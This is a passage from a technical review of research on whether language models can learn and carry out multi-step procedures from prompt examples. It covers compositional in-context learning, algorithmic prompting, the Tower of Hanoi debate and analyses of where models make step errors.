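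Accuracy still fell as part examples accumulated, even when the researchers rewrote each example of the whole to include the intermediate state, as in "* Rich Humble # → Poor Proud # → Proud Poor". The models usually wrote two steps, as they should, but applied the wrong operation in one of them. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" but then took the opposites again while swapping, which gave "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink".

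Many open models seem to imitate a nearby example, but not all do. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 open models on prompts that define made-up word endings. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", and an example shows that one big zud is "zud-or-um". The model must then give the word for many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example's endings gives "wug-or-um".

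Six models clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since the older Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller and newer Qwen3-1.7B composed. However, this task is easier than opposites and swap because it is separable in Xu's terms, meaning that each ending can be looked up without knowing the other.

Yang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 2 7B, through training. It could reproduce the individual endings, and the combinations shown in the prompt, hundreds of billions of training tokens before it could pick out the missing combination. A model can therefore learn every part of a task long before it can combine them.

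### Showing which step an example belongs to

Liu and colleagues argue that part examples can help if the model knows which step each one illustrates. They support this with a mathematical analysis of a procedure with T steps, each using one of H possible operations. A learner that treats the procedure as a single unit has to choose among H^T candidates, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to T. If the learner also mistakes part examples for whole ones, those examples act as wrong answers, and its error rate stays high for some procedures.

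A learner that knows which step each example shows, and that sees the intermediate states, can check each step separately. Suppose every wrong operation differs from the right one on at least a share ε of inputs. One wrong operation then survives k examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. To rule out all the wrong operations at every step, with a probability of failure of at most δ, the learner needs about

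k = (ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε

examples for each step. With eight possible operations, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 12 examples for a two-step procedure and 15 for a ten-step one. The learner that treats the procedure as a single unit needs 15 and 48 examples, by the corresponding formula, just to guarantee an error rate below one half.

This proves that a suitable learning method exists, but it doesn't show that language models use it. The guarantee also holds without part examples if the prompt contains enough worked examples of the whole. Part examples are therefore most useful when examples of the whole are scarce.

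The researchers first tried labelling every example "simple1", "simple2" or "composite". With five whole examples in the prompt, the labels raised average accuracy for all nine models tested, by between 0.1 points (Llama 2 13B) and 11.4 points (Llama-7B). But adding part examples still lowered accuracy, because the labels identify the task but not its place in the procedure.

Their next method, Expanded Chain-of-Thought, does specify the place. It writes every part example as a worked example of the whole with some of the states missing:

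| Example of | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |

The next table compares it with ordinary examples and ordinary worked examples. The prompts contained 30 examples of each part and two of the whole. The figures are percentages averaged over the nine tasks.

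| Model | Input-output examples | Worked examples | Expanded Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 30B | 67.6 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 65B | 63.4 | 64.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
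| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |

The twelve models averaged 63.6% with input-output examples, 66.7% with worked examples and 73.4% with Expanded Chain-of-Thought. With the expanded format, most models also gained accuracy from additional part examples instead of losing it.

The results differed for the two strongest newer models, Llama 3.3 70B and the larger DeepSeek-distilled model. Ordinary worked examples alone raised their scores by about 15 points, and the expanded format added little or nothing. Better models may infer where a part example belongs without being shown. Liu and colleagues did not test any frontier models, so this is a guess.

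The expanded format requires the prompt writer to know the order of the operations and assign every example to its step, so the writer does most of the composing for the model, as in PERM's phase-by-phase examples. The gains show that models can use examples of the parts when someone has already put them in order.

Even with examples of every part, the model has to be able to learn and carry out each one. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse a procedure in which every step gets its own set of examples. They bound the total error by a sum over the steps, so one bad step can make the whole procedure fail. Each step contributes the risk of misidentifying the operation, which shrinks exponentially with more examples, and the model's own inaccuracy, which more examples do not necessarily reduce.

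They illustrate this with a version of Llama 3.2 3B that they had trained to add six-digit numbers. They gave it two plans for adding seven-digit numbers. One used only operations the model had practised, and the other required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps. With the second plan, the model did worse than when it wrote the answer directly.

The choice of examples matters too. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so they don't show which one is meant. On a task that pairs countries with sports, Tong and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B scored 60% with eight distinctive examples and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

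### Models trained to expect the parts first

In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on sequences that showed the parts before the whole. This training could teach the networks to use examples of the parts when performing the whole, whereas the models in Liu's experiments had no particular training to do so.

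Their task uses two hidden numbers, a and b. One part computes a^x, the other computes b^x, and the whole computes b^(a^x), keeping only the remainder after division by 59 each time. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 2, the whole first gives 2² = 4 and then 6⁴ = 1,296, which leaves a remainder of 57. Some networks trained on sequences that gave examples of both parts and then examples of the whole, an arrangement the researchers call an in-context curriculum. Other networks trained on the same tasks, but none of their sequences contained both the parts and the whole. The test used pairs of a and b that had not occurred together in training.

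Networks trained with the curriculum could usually answer the first question about the whole before seeing any example of it. They also made fewer errors than the comparison networks did after an equally long sequence containing only examples of the whole.

To check that the networks used the parts, Lee and colleagues showed part examples for one pair of numbers and then asked about the whole for a different pair. Networks trained with eight or ten examples of each part, and at most eight of the whole, failed completely, and correct examples of the whole did not help them recover. Networks trained with four examples of each part and 16 of the whole recovered slightly. These networks apparently combined the parts when they had no examples of the whole, but also learned directly from examples of the whole.

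Examples of the parts can thus be very useful to a model if such examples reliably predicted what came next in its training. Lee and colleagues point out that textbooks often have this structure, introducing simple elements before combining them. But their evidence comes from a single arithmetic task and eight-layer networks, which are tiny compared with a language model.

### When the model already knows the parts

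A model may also fail to combine things it learned in training. It may know which country a park is in and what that country's capital is, but fail to name the capital when given only the park. In 2022, Press and colleagues found this failure in GPT-3 and named it the compositionality gap.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models. For two operations f and g, they took the cases in which a model correctly computes both f(x) from x and g(f(x)) from f(x). The gap is the share of those cases in which the model gets g(f(x)) wrong when given only x. Each prompt had ten input-output examples of the task being tested, so for a composed task the model saw ten examples of the whole procedure.

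The main comparison used four tasks with 100 questions each: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 and doubling, naming the capital of a park's country, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the 70B and 405B models. Among the newest models tested, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

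Some of this gap comes from models struggling to infer the task rather than to combine its parts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B nearly closed it.

A correct answer does not prove that the model combined the parts either. The researchers decoded the internal states of Llama 3 3B to see whether the intermediate result appeared there. When the task was to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the translation. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they detected no trace of the director, which suggests that the model went directly from the film to the year.

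Small models still show the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a paper from November 2026, tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 two-step questions. The models could supply nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly. A typical mistake was to stop halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Liu's models made much the same mistake, performing only one of two operations.

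Combining tasks can lower accuracy even when they aren't chained. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) put unrelated science questions together in one prompt, so no answer depended on another. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when answering ten at once, even though it had answered each question correctly in all three runs when asked separately. Chance may explain a little of this drop, since three correct runs don't guarantee a fourth, but handling several tasks together appears to lower accuracy too.

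*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for newer models. Each question requires combining several facts, such as naming the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and the model has to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-fact questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-fact questions.

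In another experiment, Greenblatt put the facts themselves in the prompt, as one lookup table for each step. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. This is close to giving a model complete examples of each part and asking for the whole. However, the questions stated how to combine the tables, so Opus 4.5 only had to do the lookups in order.

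## Does spelling out the algorithm in the prompt make it reliable?

Spelling out an algorithm in the prompt has greatly improved accuracy on some procedures, but it hasn't made models reliable. In 2022, very detailed worked examples raised one model's accuracy on 19-digit addition from 9.5% to 90.5%. In 2024 and 2025, researchers who put an algorithm in the prompt saw either gains that faded on larger problems or no gain. The prompts differed widely in what they spelled out, which explains some of the difference in results.

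### Writing out every carry

Ordinary worked examples can leave a rule ambiguous even when they show every intermediate value. In 182 + 376, the units give 8 with no carry, the tens give 15 with a carry of 1, and the hundreds give 5 with no carry. The intended rule is that a column carries when its sum is 10 or more. But the example also fits the rule that the tens column always carries, or that a column carries when one digit is odd and the other even.

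Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, tried to remove this kind of ambiguity with what they call algorithmic prompting. Their worked examples explain each step in words and show how every value comes about. Laid out in this way, 182 + 376 looks roughly like this:

| Digits left | Add the last digits and the carry | Write | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
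| 182 and 376 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 8 | 8 is less than 10, so 0 |
| 18 and 37 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | 15 is at least 10, so 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 5 is less than 10, so 0 |
| none | no carry remains | | The answer is 558 |

The last column gives the reason for each carry. The first column copies the remaining digits, so the model always works on the last digit and never has to find, say, the fourth digit from the right. Leaving out either feature significantly lowered accuracy.

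The tests used OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code. The addition prompt had three examples with answers of up to five digits, and the test problems had answers of up to 19 digits, the longest that fit within the model's 8,000-token limit. The table gives accuracy at the greatest length tested for each task. Parity means deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, so guessing gives 50%.

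| Task | Length | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The baselines are not very demanding. For addition and subtraction they are input-output examples, and for multiplication they are worked examples whose steps Codex wrote. Comparison with a "scratchpad" prompt, which showed the digits and carries of each addition but not how they were derived, is a better test of the value of detail. The scratchpad prompt did extremely badly, and adding the derivations improved it a great deal. Accuracy also fell as the numbers grew when the prompt described the method without any examples.

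The amount of detail the prompt needed depended on what Codex could already do. Codex could multiply a number of up to three digits by a single digit without help, but did much worse with longer numbers. The multiplication prompt therefore left those small multiplications to the model and spelled out only how to split the numbers and add up the results.

Zhou, Nova and colleagues also checked whether Codex was following the steps. Whenever it answered an addition problem correctly, all its intermediate steps were correct too. They then put mistakes into the examples. Mistakes in a minority of the steps did little harm, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero when every step contained the same kind of mistake. If Codex had been copying only the layout and adding in its own way, the mistakes should have mattered much less.

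This is good evidence that a prompt can control how a model executes an algorithm, at least one as familiar as addition. Codex still got about one in ten of the longest additions and a third of the longest subtractions wrong. GPT-4 did worse with an unfamiliar procedure, scoring only 42% on PERM with a hand-designed algorithm in the prompt.

### Combining algorithms in one prompt

Examples of the parts mostly hurt performance in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but they helped in Zhou, Nova and colleagues' work. Their prompt had two examples of adding two numbers, one of adding three numbers, and one of turning a multiplication into repeated addition, so that 3 × 7 becomes 7 + 7 + 7. Codex did far better with this prompt than with ordinary worked examples. Accuracy was much lower when they removed the simpler examples and kept only the one for the extended task.

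One likely reason for the difference is that the example of the whole task showed exactly where the two-number additions belonged. In Liu's prompts, a model had to work that out from a shared symbol. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers scored only problems whose full working fitted into the model's context.

Combining addition and subtraction in one prompt also worked. Using two addition and four subtraction examples barely affected accuracy on addition. Removing the addition examples made subtraction significantly less accurate, and replacing them with two more subtraction examples restored the accuracy. The addition examples therefore helped with subtraction about as much as extra subtraction examples did.

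Combining an algorithm with a very different skill worked less well. Inserting the addition algorithm into worked examples of school word problems let Codex handle larger numbers but made it worse at reasoning about the problems.

Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues introduced the same year, spells out how to break a problem down. The model first lists simpler subproblems, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", it first solves "think, machine" and then adds the "g" from "learning". On lists of 12 words, this method was 74.0% accurate, while ordinary worked examples reached 31.8% with two examples and 38.4% with eight. The main result was on SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On commands requiring longer sequences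 than those in its training set, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and ordinary worked examples 16.2%. The prompts contained 8 examples of splitting a command and 14 of translating one, chosen to cover every kind of phrase in the test.

### Stacking blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, doubted that such prompts teach general procedures. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time into a required configuration. In their simplest version, every block starts on the table and the solver must build a single stack in a stated order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn.

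The researchers wrote prompts of increasing specificity:

- The most general just adds "let's think step by step".
- A "progression proof" works for any planning problem. It shows the state before and after every action and explains why the action is allowed.
- A universal Blocksworld algorithm takes every stack apart, puts the blocks on the table, and builds the required stacks.
- A stacking prompt covers only the simplest version, where the blocks are already on the table.

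The table shows accuracy on 261 problems of the simplest version, in percent.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Request for steps | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Progression proof | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking examples without steps | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Stacking prompt | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

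Stechly and colleagues conclude that only very specific prompts help, but their results don't fully support this. The universal algorithm, which applies to every Blocksworld problem, did nearly as well as the stacking prompt for both GPT-4 models and beat it for Claude. The progression proof failed, but it explains only why an action is legal, not how to choose the next one. Performance seems to have depended on whether the prompt contained a usable method.

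The finding about stack size is stronger. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20. Accuracy fell drastically with every prompt as the stacks grew, and the gains from prompting did not extend beyond a handful of blocks. A person who understood the method from a three-block example could easily apply it to ten blocks.

They found much the same with GPT-4-Turbo on tasks from earlier chain-of-thought research. The exception was tracking whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips. With worked examples of the kind Wei and colleagues had used, accuracy on that task was perfect up to four steps and didn't drop below 90% until 31. When the task was to join the last letters of a list of words, accuracy soon fell to the level of prompts without steps. The wrong answers on longer lists tended to contain the right letters, but in the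 wrong order or number. Average accuracy on this task was 51%, but it fell to 26% when the required letter moved one place to the right with each word, so that "cat, dog, sun" gives "con".

On two of these tasks, the content of the examples barely mattered. Incorrect worked examples gave 96.8% on coin flips and 48.2% on last letters, compared with 98.9% and 51.1% for correct ones. Simply asking for steps did about as well. The model probably already had its own method for both tasks, as with GPT-4 on nested formulas. The content mattered much more when Zhou, Nova and colleagues corrupted their addition examples.

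Stechly and colleagues also investigated why accuracy falls with length. They built nested arithmetic problems in which every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9. These problems can involve only 118 operations, and all five models they checked got every one right. Yet accuracy collapsed on long expressions. They infer that the models had failed to learn the algorithm, since errors in the individual operations could not be accumulating.

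That inference goes too far. To evaluate a long expression, a model must also find the innermost brackets, copy the rest accurately and put each result back in the right place. Those operations were not tested, and even frontier models make mistakes when copying long strings. The models may have had the correct algorithm but made mistakes in these steps.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of planning ability. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more newly created planning tasks than the best specialised program. That finding doesn't show whether a newer model would learn an unfamiliar procedure from a three-block example, because newer models may have been trained extensively on planning.

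### The Tower of Hanoi with the solution supplied

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255.

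Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, was almost perfect at 5 disks and began to fail at about 8. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and none with 9. The researchers then added the standard recursive algorithm to the prompt:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks onto it, again using this procedure.

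Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt did not improve accuracy, which still collapsed at about the same problem size. Shojaee and colleagues had expected an improvement, because following an algorithm should take much less computation than finding one. They took the result as evidence that the models have trouble executing logical steps.

The prompt spelled out much less than Zhou, Nova and colleagues' addition examples did. It gave the algorithm as pseudocode and listed the seven moves that solve three disks, but never showed how the pseudocode produces those moves. Following the pseudocode for eight disks requires keeping track of up to eight nested calls. A model would have far less to remember if it moved the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction on every odd move, and made the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk on every even move. An example that wrote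 out the pegs after each of these moves would have been a fairer test of whether detailed prompting works.

Another objection is that the models already knew the algorithm, which appears in many textbooks, so supplying it gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers must swap sides. Again, supplying the algorithm did not help. But the pseudocode for this puzzle is only a backtracking search, which tries every move and goes back when it gets stuck. The model still has to find the solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well models follow prescribed steps.

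### Replies and reruns

The most widely discussed reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen argued that the models had reached their output limits. One model cut short a list of moves, writing that this was "to avoid making this too long".

The eight-disk solution fits well within a limit of 64,000 tokens, since it takes only about 2,550 at ten tokens per move. Lawsen first calculated that models would run out of room at about seven disks, assuming that they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. After other researchers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen revised the estimate to 12 or 13 disks for the 64,000-token limit.

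Lawsen then proposed that models stop early because they misestimate how much output space they have. That may explain some unfinished answers, but not illegal moves, since stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move in 8-disk solutions typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

Lawsen was also right about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original paper counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, and point out that most models failed with three pairs anyway, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

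Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. This confirms that the models knew the algorithm and explains why supplying it made no difference, since their difficulty was in carrying it out move by move. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM commentary that otherwise sides with the critics of language models, concedes that many people have the same difficulty with eight disks.

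Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Output length is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although the model also had to work out again, at each new request, how far the solution had got.

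The River Crossing results were very different once the puzzles were solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, which seems right for puzzles that require a search. The Tower of Hanoi requires no search once the solver knows the method.

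Other tests from 2025 found about the same limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 could write out complete solutions for up to roughly seven or eight disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a 7-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Its first 22 moves are correct, but it then makes an illegal move and eventually declares the puzzle solved at move 63. A 7-disk puzzle needs 127 moves, while 63 is the number needed for six disks.

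These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the limit of about eight disks may not apply to current ones. The reruns also didn't test whether an algorithm in the prompt would help models solve the puzzle. The original experiment, with its unexplained pseudocode, is the only evidence from the debate on that question.

### What examples with steps can teach in principle

Theory explains more clearly why showing the steps should help. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, consider a learner that receives examples of a k-step procedure with all the intermediate values. As in Liu and colleagues' analysis, the learner works out each step separately, then chains them together.

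The main result is that a family of tasks is learnable in this way if every single step is. The number of examples needed depends on the hardest step, because every example illustrates all the steps at once. The overall error has the bound

overall error ≤ c × (error of step 1 + … + error of step k)

where c depends on how strongly later steps magnify earlier errors. Yang, Li and Wipf also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can carry out this learning while it reads the prompt.

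Without the steps, the same kind of learner cannot learn some tasks, however many examples it gets. One is a version of parity in which only some positions count and the learner isn't told which. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and suppose the first, second and fourth positions count. For the input (−1, +1, −1, −1), the answer is the product of those three values, +1. An added step replaces the irrelevant third value with +1, giving (−1, +1, +1, −1), and the answer is then the product of the whole list. This step shows the learner which positions matter, and the remaining multiplication is the same for every version of the task.

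This worked in practice for GPT-4o. With 100 examples of ten bits, four of which counted, adding the step to the examples raised its accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 94%. When all ten bits counted, accuracy stayed at about 50%. In that case the added step changes nothing, and the model still has to multiply ten values at once.

The guarantee rests on some strong assumptions:

- The number of steps is fixed. As it grows, the constant c can grow exponentially, so the bound says little about long procedures.
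- The new problem comes from the same distribution as the examples. A prompt with three-block stacks therefore carries no guarantee for a stack of ten.
- Each step is simple enough for a particular kind of learner, which fits a linear rule to a fixed set of features.
- The network has suitable weights and enough layers for the number of steps. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

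Procedures that repeat a single rule may be easier. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi et al., 2025) shows that when the same rule produces every step, the number of training examples needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain. Addition uses the same rule for every column, which may partly explain why Codex could go from 5 digits to 19. But the result is about how many training examples a learner needs to find the rule.

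In a last experiment, Yang, Li and Wipf tested how much accuracy drops when examples leave out a step. They chained simple operations on two integers, such as replacing the first with the sum of both, and gave GPT-4o ten examples of each chain. The model had to infer the operations and apply them to new numbers. With two operations, it succeeded 92% of the time when the examples showed the intermediate values and 35% when they didn't. It did better even on eight operations with every value shown, at 56%, but that was still well below the 97% it scored on a single operation.

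## At which steps do models go wrong?

Models usually go wrong in long procedures by miscalculating a step or losing track of a value, for example by using the wrong one. Miscalculation is the more common first error when the numbers are awkward, but tracking errors make up a growing share as procedures get longer. The first error also tends to come early, within the first 10 to 40% of the procedure for most models in the largest study.

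### Locating an error

One way to check a value that a model has written is to compare it with the true value, which a program finds by running the procedure. Another is to compare it with the value the model should have got from its own earlier values. Step accuracy relies on this second check. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) applies both checks to the state that a model reports at each turn of a conversation.

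*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-step procedure that shows the difference. S1 and S2 are the inputs, here 6 and 3.

| Step | Instruction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 18 − 6 = 12 |

Panda and colleagues sort a model's first wrong step into six types. An operand is a number that goes into an operation.

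| Type of slip | Example | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | Step 4: 2 × 9 = 16 | 10 |
| Wrong operand | Step 5: 18 − 2 = 16, using S5 instead of S4 | 16 |
| Operands swapped | Step 3: 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong operation | Step 2: 9 + 3 = 12 | 24 |
| Skipped step | No step 4, so step 5 becomes 2 − 6 = −4 | −4 |
| Working ends early | Stops after step 3 | 2 |

They count wrong operands, swapped operands and skipped steps as state-tracking errors.

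In the wrong-operation example, the model's values are 9, 12, 4, 36 and 24. Only the first is right, but the last three steps follow correctly from the mistaken 12, so step accuracy is four out of five.

Neither check catches every error. Step 2 subtracts the number that step 1 added, so S4 always equals S1. A model that mistakenly used S1 instead of S4 in step 5 would still get every value right.

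### One slip, many wrong values

Dziri and colleagues classify every value in a model's working, including those after the first error. A local error is a wrong value calculated from correct inputs, like the 12 in the wrong-operation example. A propagation error is a wrong value that comes from applying a correct operation to wrong inputs, like the 4, 36 and 24 that follow. A restoration error is a correct value that comes from a wrong calculation. For example, a model that wrote 2 × 9 = 16 and then 16 − 6 = 12 would have reached the right answer because its second mistake cancelled the first.

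Dziri and colleagues applied these categories to GPT-4 with few-shot prompts and to a version of GPT-3 they had trained further on the tasks. The tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. Almost all values were correct at early steps, but the share of correct values fell sharply towards zero at later ones. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They took this as a sign that the models could perform single steps but not plan and compose them.

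That conclusion doesn't follow from the error counts. One early slip can make every later value wrong, so propagation errors would outnumber local ones even in a model that had fully learned the procedure and made only occasional mistakes.

The restoration errors are better evidence that the models weren't following the steps. They were common in the logic puzzles and the list task. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training examples, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models' original training data contained many such products but few of the intermediate steps.

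They also claim more broadly that models solve composed tasks by matching fragments of computation they have seen before, without learning the general method. To test this, they counted how often each value, together with everything it depended on, appeared in the training data. Fragments from correctly solved problems appeared significantly more often than fragments from wrongly solved ones. This correlation doesn't establish the claim, because practice also helps a learner who knows the method, and the common fragments may have been easier.

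Later evidence suggests that larger models rely less on memory, at least for multiplication. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99 and compared their accuracy with how often the text of the problems appears on the web. The correlation fell from 0.265 for the smallest model to 0.037 for the largest. Part of that fall may come from high accuracy, since the largest model got 98.6% right and so there were few errors to correlate. The models' mistakes are better evidence of the change. The smallest model gave 2 as the answer to 1 × 1, while the 32B model gave 1006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. The 32B model got the last digit right, so its error looks like a bad carry.

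Multiplication scores have also improved greatly for models that reason before answering. In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which used a different set of problems, reports 97.8% for GPT-5 with maximal reasoning but 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

### Following instructions on strings and lists

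*PROCBENCH* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could follow fully stated procedures that need almost no arithmetic. In one of its 23 tasks, the model has to delete letters from a string one at a time and report every intermediate string. Starting from "hchouumkd" and deleting c, u, h, k, d, o, h and m gives "hhouumkd", then "hhoumkd", and eventually "u". The table shows the percentage of attempts in which selected models got the entire sequence right.

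| Model | 2–6 steps | 7–16 steps | 17–25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.6 | 56.3 | 33.3 |
| o1-mini | 72.2 | 48.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 22.1 | 11.5 |

The share of problems that o1-preview got wrong at the first step hardly changed with length. Those failures can't be due to errors building up, so o1-preview had probably misunderstood the instructions. The required layout doesn't seem to explain them. A model that listed the starting string, which the prompt forbids, would put every later string one place out and score zero on the step-by-step measure, but its final answer would still be right. Final answers were wrong about as often as whole sequences.

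Some errors may come from the scoring, because GPT-4o converted every response into a standard format before a program checked it. The results are also two years old, and all seven models now have successors.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this kind on 15 open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. Their benchmark has 55,000 procedures like the five-step one above, each 5 to 95 steps long. Some use a single operation, while others mix all four. The prompt states every step, so the model doesn't have to infer any steps or work out their order.

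First-answer accuracy is the share of procedures for which a model's first answer is correct. The figures on individual steps come from the ten models that showed their working in at least half their outputs.

| Measure | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error | 88.8% | 28.4% |
| State-tracking errors, as a share of first errors | 22.5% | 36.3% |
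| Missing answers, as a share of wrong answers | 28.8% | 43.1% |

The 28.4% in the second row is better than it looks, because over 95 steps it means an average of 27 correct steps before the first error, far more than a five-step procedure contains. The models could often complete many steps correctly, but not all 95.

Arithmetic errors were the most common first error at every look-back distance, which is how many steps back a procedure may reach for its values. At look-back 1, each step combines the latest result with S2, while at look-back 7 it may need any of the last seven results. In procedures with mixed operations, wrong operands made up 14.8% of first errors at look-back 1 and 22–26% at longer distances. First-answer accuracy for the ten models fell from 32.4% at look-back 1 to 22.1% at look-back 7, with most of the drop by look-back 4. GPT-4 had a comparable problem on PERM, where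 it found the right matches but got wrong which ones went left.

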